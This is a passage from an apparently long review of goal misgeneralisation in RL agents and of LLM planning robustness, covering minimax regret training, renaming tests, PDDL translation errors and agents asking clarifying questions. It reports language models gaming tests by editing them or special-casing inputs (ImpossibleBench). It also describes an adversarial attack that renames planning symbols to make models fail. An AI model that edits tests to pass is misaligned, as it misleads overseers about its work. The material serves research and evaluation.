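Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When they replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent kept following despite repeated penalties and scored far below a random policy. Its input included the reward it had just received, so it had the information it needed to stop. An agent that had simply broken down would have done less harm. This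 agent did break down when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, and it got stuck near the edge of the map.

These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation occurs, but not how often. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it, although nobody designed the one with the partner to do so.

### Looking for the levels that separate the goals

Standard training aims for a high average reward, so a rare mistake lowers the agent's score only slightly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why an agent may keep the wrong goal even when pursuing it fails in some training levels. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in 99% of levels. A policy that always goes to the corner earns nothing in the other 1%, but its average reward is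 still 0.99.

The regret of a policy on a level is the best return that any policy could get there minus the return that this policy gets:

regret(π, level) = best return on the level − return of π on the level

| Policy | Average return in training | Largest regret on any level |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 1.00 | 0 |
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1 |

The policies have almost the same average return but differ as much as possible in worst-case regret. The goal of minimax regret training is to minimize worst-case regret.

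Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result about each objective. Real training rarely finds the exact optimum, so they assume it stops within ε of the best possible average. If the levels that separate the two goals make up no more than a share ε of training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still fall within that margin. The proof does not establish how likely this is.

This cannot happen with minimax regret. The policy can observe which level it is in, so an ideal policy would have zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of that ideal has regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it might meet later. The guarantee covers only levels in the training method's set of possible levels.

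In practice, a second program, the adversary, estimates the agent's regret on different levels and keeps choosing those where the regret seems high. A mouse that ignores the cheese will then get more and more levels with the cheese away from the corner. One version of the adversary can only choose among levels from the ordinary generator, while another, called ACCEL, also makes small edits to levels.

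Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with domain randomisation in three grid worlds. The first was the maze with the cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese normally lay on a dish, and the researchers tested whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the dish when the two were apart. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the levels that separated the goals.

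Domain randomisation needed about 10% of training levels to be separating levels to produce the right goal in the corner and keys worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. The 2% that Langosco and colleagues reported for CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact knowledge of the best possible return on each level, was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

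Exact knowledge of that kind is rarely available, so the more realistic methods estimated the best possible return on a level as the highest the agent had ever achieved there. In the keys world this estimate was too low, because an agent rarely gets a high return by chance on a level with few chests. For example, if the best possible return on a level is 3 and the agent has never got more than 1, getting 1 again gives an estimated regret of 0 but a true regret of 2. Estimated regret was therefore small on the levels where the agent had most to learn, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation.

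An adversary also cannot choose a level that it has no way of producing. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one, so it had no separating levels to choose when the generator produced none. In a further experiment, where edits could create such levels, ACCEL prevented the failure even when the generator produced none. The search thus reduces how much the designer must foresee, but someone still has to build a generator or editor that can produce separating levels.

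The method also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels. If a designer's reward has no term for lava, training on levels full of lava will teach the robot that lava is a good short cut, and the robot's regret under that reward will be low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest treating the goal as uncertain in such levels, which is close to what inverse reward design does.

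### Predicting the goal from the training history

Minimax regret is meant to prevent agents from learning the wrong goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goal an agent would learn. Their agents looked for coloured shapes in small mazes, earning 1 for reaching the goal object and losing 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goal objects.

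Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one goal each, then trained copies of each agent on one of eight second goals, which produced another 96. The main analysis used these 108 agents. Another 190, trained with a distracting object in some mazes, brought the total to 298. To test the agents, Brown and Young put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

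Nothing in training required the agents to have orderly preferences between objects. To check whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. The larger the difference between two scores, the more often the agent should choose the higher-scoring object. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, the higher-scoring object was the one the agent chose more often. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, but this doesn't mean that their training history predicted those choices, because the scores came from each agent's own behaviour in the test.

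The shape of the training goal usually influenced later choices more than its colour did. A cross had the strongest influence and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that mainly went for red objects. Langosco and colleagues' agent had also favoured colour over shape when it chose the yellow gem. Agents may not show the same preference in another game, where objects may look quite different.

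Early goals had lasting effects. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent relied more on that feature and learned less about the new goal's other feature. For example, an agent that already went for red objects could find a red cross without relying much on its shape.

Brown and Young's predictive model reproduces these effects by simulating training with a few numbers in place of the 4.8 million parameters in each network. In its simplest form, each feature has a weight, and an object's value v is the sum of the weights of its colour and shape. The probability that the agent goes for the object, when the only alternative is to reach nothing, is

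e^v / (1 + e^v)

Training raises the weights of the goal's features until the goal reaches a fixed target value. If the target is 1, the weights start at 0, and all features learn at the same speed, a red diamond gets half its value from "red" and half from "diamond". If the next goal is a red cross, it already has a value of 0.5 because it is red, and training divides the remaining 0.5 equally between "red" and "cross".

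| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

After both stages, the diamond's weight is unchanged, red's weight has grown, and the cross has half the weight it would have had without the earlier training. The agent would still value a diamond more than a cross of the same non-red colour, even though the cross was its most recent goal.

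In the full model, some features can be learned faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. All the agents share the model's 57 parameters. Given only the training history, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases by one measure, and in 79.0% by a stricter measure that ignores how often the agent reached neither object. Brown and Young calculated both percentages on agents they had also used to fit the model. However, the model's error was only about 1% larger on training histories not used for fitting, so overfitting does not seem to be a serious problem.

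A version that used only the latest goal did clearly worse, with a stricter figure of 71.7%. A version that used both goals but not their order did almost as well as the full model. Knowing the earlier goal therefore helps a good deal in predicting these agents' choices, but knowing the order of the goals adds little on average.

All these results come from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of maze, with at most two training stages. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they could not directly measure how much the results vary by chance. Their model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit a goal such as "keep the customer's data private". They hope to extend the approach to language models, which go through several stages of training, but have not yet tested it on them.

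### Language models that exploit their tests

With language models, it is often hard to tell whether the reward or the generalisation was at fault. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Perhaps the training contained few harmful requests, so giving informative answers earned the same ratings as pursuing the intended goal. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left the question open.

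Programming tasks offer a more precise check, since developers can reward a model automatically when its code passes a set of tests. The tests are a written reward in the sense of inverse reward design, and they stand in for a program that does what the user asked. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) separates passing the tests from doing what the user asked by giving models tasks in which the tests conflict with the written specification. Suppose the specification requires a function to round 2.7 down to 2, but a test passes only if the function returns 3. No honest solution can satisfy both, so a model that passes has departed from the specification, perhaps by adding a special case for that input or editing the test.

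Such a task is in effect a separating level for language models, because it shows which of two goals the model's behaviour serves when they conflict. The result is easy to interpret only if the instructions make clear that the specification takes priority. Otherwise, a programmer might reasonably assume that the test was right and the specification out of date. Explaining the model's behaviour also requires knowing what its training rewarded. The cause is reward misspecification if training rewarded special cases like this one, but if training never rewarded an exploit, the model must have generalised badly from a correct reward.

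Exploits can also distort measurements of what a model can do. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 programming tasks, but 20 of those passes come from editing the tests. Its success rate is 60% if exploits count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. A reader who saw only the higher figure would overestimate how much work the model could do as its users intended.

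## From 2022: language models that plan worse when the wording is unfamiliar

Like exploits, contamination can inflate a language model's score. Contamination means that the model's training text included the test problem or one very like it. Researchers can seldom rule this out, because the training text is vast and developers rarely publish it. Even full access would not settle the matter, because the text might lack a particular block-stacking problem but contain thousands of similar ones with solutions. Researchers have no agreed measure of how different a problem must be to count as out-of-distribution.

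They therefore often take a familiar problem, keep its structure and change the names. Here is the Blocksworld operator with which a robot hand puts block x on block y, first with ordinary names and then with meaningless ones:

```
stack(x, y)
  preconditions:  holding(x); clear(y)
  delete:         holding(x); clear(y)
  add:            on(x, y); clear(x); hand-empty

act3(x, y)
  preconditions:  pred2(x); pred5(y)
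  delete:         pred2(x); pred5(y)
  add:            pred7(x, y); pred5(x); pred1
```

Renaming doesn't affect a planner, because it only checks whether the name of a fact matches the name in a precondition, regardless of what the words mean in English. The renamed problem has the same solutions, so if a language model solves clearly fewer problems after the change, the names must be the reason.

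*PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark by Karthik Valmeekam and others, includes problems in ordinary wording and in two disguised versions, one using random strings and the other using misleading words. In the misleading version, called Mystery Blocksworld, "stack" becomes "overcome", and a block "craves" the block it is on. The idea goes back to Drew McDermott, who disguised a problem for the 1998 planning competition. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), he wanted to check that the planners did not depend on the subject of the problem.

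A drop in score after renaming shows that the model relied on the names, but it doesn't show how. The model may have recalled solutions it had seen, or ordinary words may have made the rules easier to track, as they probably do for people. A small drop doesn't rule out contamination, because a model may recognise a problem from its structure.

### From near-total failure to partial success

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, but only 1 when the names were replaced with misleading words and none when they were replaced with random strings. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a language model trained on planning problems, but never on renamed ones, produced no valid plans for renamed Blocksworld. It tended to ignore the new rules in its prompt and answer with actions from the original Blocksworld, without any sign that the problem was different.

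OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, did far better a year later in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

| Share of 600 Blocksworld problems solved | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

These problems were small, with three to five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that a classical planner, Fast Downward, solved all 600 Mystery problems in about a quarter of a second each. It also proposes testing why renaming lowers a model's score by giving the model a dictionary from the strange names back to the ordinary ones. If the model can combine several steps of reasoning, the dictionary should close most of the gap between its scores on the two versions, since it already solves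 the ordinary one.

A high score on problems with ordinary names is hard to interpret, because it can come from training on similar problems. In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Gemini 1.0 on optimal Blocksworld plans. The model then solved 96% of problems with 3 to 7 blocks, but 67% of a set with 8 to 20 blocks. A model whose training text happened to contain many such plans might score similarly without its developer knowing why.

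In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models released between June 2024 and February 2025 93 problems from five planning domains (types of problem with their own objects and actions). The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, solved 63.4%, while the classical planner Fast Downward failed on only two problems. The models did well with elevators and blocks and badly with a robot bartender. Even models without special training in reasoning did well on the elevator problems, so Goebel and Zips suspected that this domain was in the training text. Because they kept the original names in each domain, they could not tell recall from reasoning.

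### The dispute over reasoning and pattern matching

Many researchers took results like these as evidence that language models match patterns rather than reason. The argument soon spread beyond planning. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned questions from a well-known test of school arithmetic into templates so they could vary the names and numbers. Models' scores varied between versions, and fell more when the numbers changed than when the names did. They fell most when a question included an irrelevant remark. For example, when a question about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, some models subtracted the five.

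In June 2025, another group at Apple, which included Mirzadeh, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on increasingly large puzzles and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15.

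Alex Lawsen replied that a model could reach its output limit before writing out so many moves, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. A replication by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and others supported the second objection more than the first. The models solved very large river-crossing puzzles when given only solvable ones. But they struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, where the solution takes only 255 moves, so the output limit did not explain every failure.

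Part of the dispute was about what language models would never be able to do, and later results have contradicted the sceptics on this. Some models can now solve more than the simplest planning problems and write out long correct plans, and renaming no longer reduces every model's score to almost nothing. For someone who has to rely on these models, how much their performance changes with the wording is still a more useful question than whether they reason.

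### Frontier models against the best planners

The most demanding comparison is by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since extended to 2026 models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. Some tasks were much larger than PlanBench's. Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and the longest plan a planner found for them had 1,194 steps.

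Each language model received the task in PDDL, with worked examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A separate program, VAL, checked every plan, and only valid plans counted. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names with random strings and ran the language models again.

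| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | none |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | none |
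| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | none |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition. A language model has now solved more of these tasks than either planner, without running a search program, which is a large change from 2023. Several of the models' plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

The lead is narrow, though, and it depends on the mix of domains, as FF-Replan's did in 2004. In Blocksworld, Childsnack, Floortile and Spanner, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 148 tasks and Scorpion Maidu 103. In the other four domains, Gemini solved 97 and Scorpion Maidu 131. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where a plan repeats the same few actions, as in Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches. Because the planners have different strengths, running all three on every task would solve at least 253 tasks, the total from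 adding up the best planner's result in each domain, and would still need very little computing power.

Renaming affected every language model that had solved anything, but it affected the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only slightly, possibly because the model recognised the domains despite the new names. Its written reasoning showed that it often worked out which domain it was dealing with. For example, it might identify Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from the structure of the grid and the moves. This happened consistently in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never in Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. In the first four domains, the model may have benefited from similar tasks in its training text, even though these particular tasks were new.

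After renaming, the model solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition had protected it, it should have lost more in the domains it did not recognise, so recall is unlikely to explain most of its success. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can draw on familiar material without naming it in its reasoning, and because chance had a considerable effect on the results. In Transport, for example, the model solved four more tasks after renaming, which the random strings can hardly have caused. The model attempted each task only once, so a difference of a few tasks in one domain means little.

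The totals also don't account for computing resources. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory to run. Renaming increased the computation even where it hardly changed the score, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning for the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

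Language models also offer no guarantees. A classical planner returns only valid plans for the problem it receives, and many planners will find a plan if one exists and they have enough time and memory. A language model can return an invalid plan that looks like a valid one. VAL caught these in the experiment, and an agent could use the same check before acting. But VAL needs a formal description of the task, which an agent working from a spoken request doesn't have. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted valid plans of any length. They say classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

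### Older models and misleading names

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) report more discouraging results in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. They tested Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, on 40 small Blocksworld tasks, replacing more and more of the names with meaningless tokens.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 0% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 0% |
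| 50% | 47.5% | 0% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 0% |

The prompt told the model how to report that it had found no plan, but the model never did. Every task had a solution, so such a report would have been wrong, but it would still have alerted the user. With all the names replaced, the model instead returned an invalid plan in 24 of the 40 tasks. Many of these plans contained malformed actions or actions that were impossible at that point. A program can easily detect such errors, but a reader may miss them.

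Forty tasks are a small sample, and the result depends on which tasks are used. In a second experiment in the same paper, the model solved 30% of Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 35% of a different set with meaningless names. Because the tasks differed, this does not contradict the first comparison. Of three smaller models also tested on both sets, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 40% to zero, Gemma 2 9B fell from 40% to 27.5%, and Mistral 7B solved nothing in either. Debnath and colleagues did not test any frontier models and make no claims about them.

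Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, looked for names that suggest something false, unlike random strings, which are only unhelpful. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to rename everything in a task. It earned a reward when another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, failed to solve the renamed task, and a bonus for choosing words far in meaning from the originals. A solver confirmed that each renamed task still had a solution.

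They then tried the names on two other models. The tasks were Blocksworld and two simple exercises in a grid world, "Unlock" (fetch a key and open a door) and "Go To Object". Here are the success rates when the models planned in a single step:

| Task and model | Ordinary names | Random English words | Names from the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
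| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| Unlock, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go To Object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go To Object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |

Feedback helped somewhat. When a checker reported DeepSeek-R1's errors and the model could try again, it solved 76% of the Blocksworld tasks despite the attacker's names, but only 27% of the Unlock tasks.

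Next, Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out from the context what each strange name meant. It recovered most of the meanings, about as well for names it had failed to plan with as for those it had planned with successfully. When they rewrote the tasks using its translations, it usually solved them. This supports the 2024 prediction that a dictionary would close much of the gap, and shows that the model could write the dictionary itself. The model could translate the names and solve the translated tasks, but it did not reliably do both when asked only for a plan.

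The model's written reasoning also showed fewer signs of doubt when more of its plans failed. In Go To Object, it contained about 34 expressions of self-correction, such as "wait", when the attacker's names did little harm, and about 4 when they caused most plans to fail. Obadinma and Zhu suggest that the model may have become less likely to detect that a correction was needed, although counting words is only a rough test of this.

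These results are compatible with those of Corrêa and colleagues. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1 with random names. It solved 41% fewer tasks in one, and its Blocksworld success rate fell by 37% in relative terms in the other. Much of the difference between the studies' overall results comes from the choice of model. Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are all older than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models' scores generally fell less in the table of 360 tasks.

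The rest comes from the choice of names. The attacker's names, like the programs that beat KataGo, came from a search for weaknesses. Few companies give their tools deceptive names on purpose, though many have internal codes and abbreviations that mean something else elsewhere. None of these studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with the attacker's names, so its small loss in performance with random strings may not carry over to misleading words.

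### A valid plan for the wrong problem

Language models interpret ordinary sentences, and planners guarantee valid plans, so an obvious design has the language model translate a request into PDDL and a planner solve the result. Renaming can still make the translation fail, even though the planner does the search. Obadinma and Zhu tested a similar method, LLMFP, in which the model restates the task as an optimisation problem and writes code to solve it. With the attacker's names, DeepSeek-R1's success on Unlock using this method fell from 98% to 3%.

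If the planner cannot parse a translation, or if the translated problem has no solution, the planner reports an error. A translation can also describe a solvable problem that is not the one the user had in mind. The planner then returns a plan that is valid for the written goal but wrong for the intended one.

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, measured how often each of these happens. Their benchmark has 145,918 pairs of a text and the correct PDDL, drawn from Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot that carries balls between rooms) and Floor Tile (robots that paint tiles). On its test set, the output of GPT-4o had these properties:

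| GPT-4o's PDDL | Share |
|---|---|
| A program could parse it | 96.1% |
| It had a solution | 94.4% |
| It described the right problem | 24.8% |

An evaluation that counted a translation as correct whenever it had a solution would therefore have reported 94.4%.

Checking the third property is difficult because one goal has many correct descriptions. If there are only two blocks, "A is on B" and "A is on B, B is on the table, and nothing is on A" describe the same goal, because the additional facts follow from the first. With a third block, they describe different goals, because B could be on top of the third block. The benchmark's method first adds to each goal every fact that must hold whenever the goal is satisfied. It then turns the two problems into graphs of objects and facts, and checks whether one graph maps exactly onto the other. If the text leaves the choice of blocks open, as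 in "make a tower of height 3", the method accepts any suitable blocks.

The 24.8% exaggerates how often a user would get the wrong plan. The models often assigned types to objects, although the Blocksworld and Gripper descriptions in their prompts did not use types. This alone made a translation incorrect, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the added types. Published versions of these domains often use types, so the models seem to have followed the version they knew rather than the one in the prompt. The model that answered renamed Blocksworld with the original actions made a similar mistake.

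Training on examples from the benchmark raised the best open model, Gemma 2 27B, to only 34.2%. All these models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. But the distinction between a solvable translation and a correct one still matters. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) scores output from a much newer model, GPT-5.5, separately on whether it passes operational checks and whether it matches the intended problem.

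*Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) covers tasks such as cooking, in which some steps take time and some can overlap. Language models wrote PDDL for these tasks that looked sound. Its actions matched the correct ones 99.08% of the time, but its durations matched only 24.17% of the time, its dependencies between steps 10.35% and its goals 1.06%.

A planner can still produce a plan when the translation omits a dependency. Suppose the request is to boil pasta, drain it and add the sauce. A correct translation requires the pasta to be drained before the sauce is added. If the language model leaves out that precondition and the goal mentions only the sauce, the shortest valid plan is to pour the sauce into the water. The paper's remedy is to have the language model write less. Its translations were much better when the target was CP-SAT, a scheduling program that needs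 fewer definitions than PDDL, and the choice of formal language mattered more than the choice of language model.

By contrast, *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that planners reliably expose errors such as undeclared objects or missing facts about the starting situation. Planners do expose errors that make a problem invalid or impossible, but they cannot detect an error that makes the problem easier, such as a missing goal condition. Every situation that satisfies the full goal also satisfies the goal with one condition removed, so any plan that achieves the full goal achieves the reduced one. Dropping a condition therefore never makes a solvable problem unsolvable, and the omission does not cause a planner error.

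This matters for systems that repair their own translations. In one step of *PDDLCoder* (2026), a language model receives PDDL files that have no solution and corrects one of them. If the files lack a fact about the starting situation, the right correction is to add it, but deleting the unreachable goal condition would also produce a plan. The model is instructed to produce semantically sound output, but the planner's success does not show which change it made.

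### Learning the operators by acting

So far the language model has mostly had to describe a single task, using operators written by a person. It can also write the operators, which would save designers much of their work. *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this in ALFRED, a simulated home where an agent follows instructions such as taking a book to the night stand. The study compared the operators that language models wrote with correct ones, using the F1 score, which is 100 when the two sets of conditions and effects match exactly.

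| Method in ALFRED | F1 score of the operators | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes the plan directly | – | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes the plan directly | – | 37% |
| GPT-4o writes operators once, planner plans | 71 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes operators once, planner plans | 76 | 0% |
| PSALM-V corrects the operators by trial, planner plans | 91 | 74% |

Operators that were about three-quarters right were worse than none. A language model that writes its own plan can often work around missing details, much as a person can usually follow a slightly faulty recipe, but a planner applies each operator exactly as written. If the operator for picking something up doesn't specify that the agent is then holding it, no plan that involves carrying anything can succeed.

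PSALM-V improves its operators by trying them out. A language model (GPT-4o in these tests) proposes a sequence of actions, and the agent carries them out until one fails. The simulator gives no reason for the failure, so the model guesses one, for example that the agent's hand was full, and revises the operators' conditions and effects. The system then builds a set of operators from its current beliefs, uses a planner to find a plan, and tries that plan in the simulator. It repeats this until a plan reaches the goal.

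To avoid overreacting to a single wrong guess, the system assigns every proposed condition or effect a probability of being included in the next set of operators. This probability starts at 1. It falls to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if the next revision omits the item, or to 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.66 if the revision proposes the opposite. If revisions keep omitting the item, its probability falls toward 0 over several rounds. Without the guesses about failures, the F1 score dropped from 91 to 64.

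PSALM-V can handle the kind of mismatch between description and world that STRIPS could not handle when the cup moved with the tray, because a wrong operator eventually leads to an action that visibly fails. A misread instruction may not cause any action to fail. PSALM-V translates the user's sentence into a formal goal at the start, with the help of the two most similar instructions from its training data, and never changes that goal. If the translation names the wrong book, every action can succeed and the formal goal can be met while the right book stays where it was.

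## From 2023: language-model agents that guess at incomplete instructions

PSALM-V never asked the user which book she meant. A language-model agent can ask a question as easily as it can call a tool, but the question interrupts the user and delays the work. Whether the agent asks should therefore depend on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

### When a question is worth its cost

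Suppose an instruction has two readings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Doing what the user meant is worth 10, doing the other thing costs 20, and a question costs 1. Acting at once on the likelier reading is worth, on average,

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

Asking and then doing the right thing is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent should ask. The same calculation led the kitchen robot to take a sensor reading before choosing a cupboard, but here the user takes the place of the sensor.

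A right act is worth 30 more than a wrong one here, so the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong, multiplied by 30, exceeds the penalty for asking. If that penalty is 1, the agent needs to be about 97% sure before it acts without asking. If the mistake is easy to undo and its penalty is only 2, the difference shrinks to 12 and 92% is enough. If the user is in an important meeting and the penalty for asking is 10, the original 70% is enough.

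Now suppose that a benchmark gives one point for a correctly finished task and nothing otherwise, and that nobody replies to questions. Guessing earns 0.7 points on average and asking earns none. With ten equally likely readings, guessing would average only 0.1 points, but that is still more than asking would earn. The score doesn't include the damage from a wrong act, so a developer who uses it to select or train agents will tend to get agents that guess.

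Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues made a similar argument about factual questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). On most benchmarks, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, and developers work to raise these scores. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a model that is 75% sure breaks even by answering, and a less confident model should abstain.

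Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that people would abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer, and that estimating uncertainty well takes extra computing power. These objections mainly concern whether companies would adopt the remedy, and they don't challenge the diagnosis. More basically, a penalty helps only if the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy. The argument also needs some adjustment for agents, because an agent can obtain missing information by asking a question, while someone taking an exam can only answer or leave a blank. A benchmark that gave credit for stopping but provided no replies to the agent's questions would not measure that benefit.

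### Calibrating a robot's doubts

The calculation needs probabilities, and a language model's scores for different actions may be poor estimates of them. Allen Ren and colleagues addressed this in *Robots That Ask For Help* with KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction. This statistical technique turns scores of unknown quality into a set of candidates that has a guaranteed chance of containing the right one.

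Given an instruction and a list of the objects present, the language model writes several possible next actions as a multiple-choice question, with an extra option for "none of these". It then scores each option. To check how reliable the scores are, the researchers collect calibration scenarios in which they know the right option, and record the score the model gave it.

Suppose there are 19 such scenarios, and the robot may leave out the right option in at most 10% of new ones. The researchers sort the 19 recorded scores and use the second-lowest as the threshold. If a new scenario comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places among the 19 old scores. Only 2 of those places are below the threshold, so the robot has a 10% chance of leaving out the right option.

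Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and the robot is told to put a Coke in the drawer. The model gives the top drawer 0.55, the bottom drawer 0.38 and "none of these" 0.07. Two options pass, so the robot asks which drawer. If the scores were 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, only the top drawer would pass and the robot would act without asking. It can do the wrong thing without asking only if the right option scored below the threshold, so this happens in at most 10% of cases, provided people answer its questions correctly.

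The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated model, but such a model makes the robot ask for help more often. If the right option often gets a low score, the threshold drops and nearly every instruction leaves several candidates. The 10% is an average, so if easy and hard instructions were equally common, the robot might be wrong on 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones.

Under distribution shift the guarantee fails, because new scores are no longer equally likely to fall in each of the 20 places. For example, if a household has its own names for things, the right option might score below 0.20 in 40% of cases. The sets would look as small as before, so the robot would go ahead with whichever single option passed, and the method would not detect the problem. Researchers could recalibrate with scenarios from the new household, but only if they knew it was different.

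### Incomplete instructions in 20,160 runs

The largest of the recent tests is *AM-Bench*, from October 2026. Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks, such as scheduling meetings, repairing software and writing reports, from two existing benchmarks. They prepared seven versions of each task. One had full instructions, and in each of the other six, either the goal, the context or a constraint was ambiguous or missing. Each of five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

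One task is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. When the goal is ambiguous, the request is for a "suitable summary" of the file. When the goal is missing, the request names the file and lists what the agent must not touch, but doesn't say what to produce. In a sales-report task, the request with ambiguous context refers to the "available" sources instead of naming the authoritative one.

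A run counts as a success if the agent finishes the task and follows every rule in the full instructions. No one answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers might have achieved by assigning each run that contained a question the average result of the same model and harness with full instructions.

| Instructions | Finished | Success | Runs with a question | Estimated success with replies |
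|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
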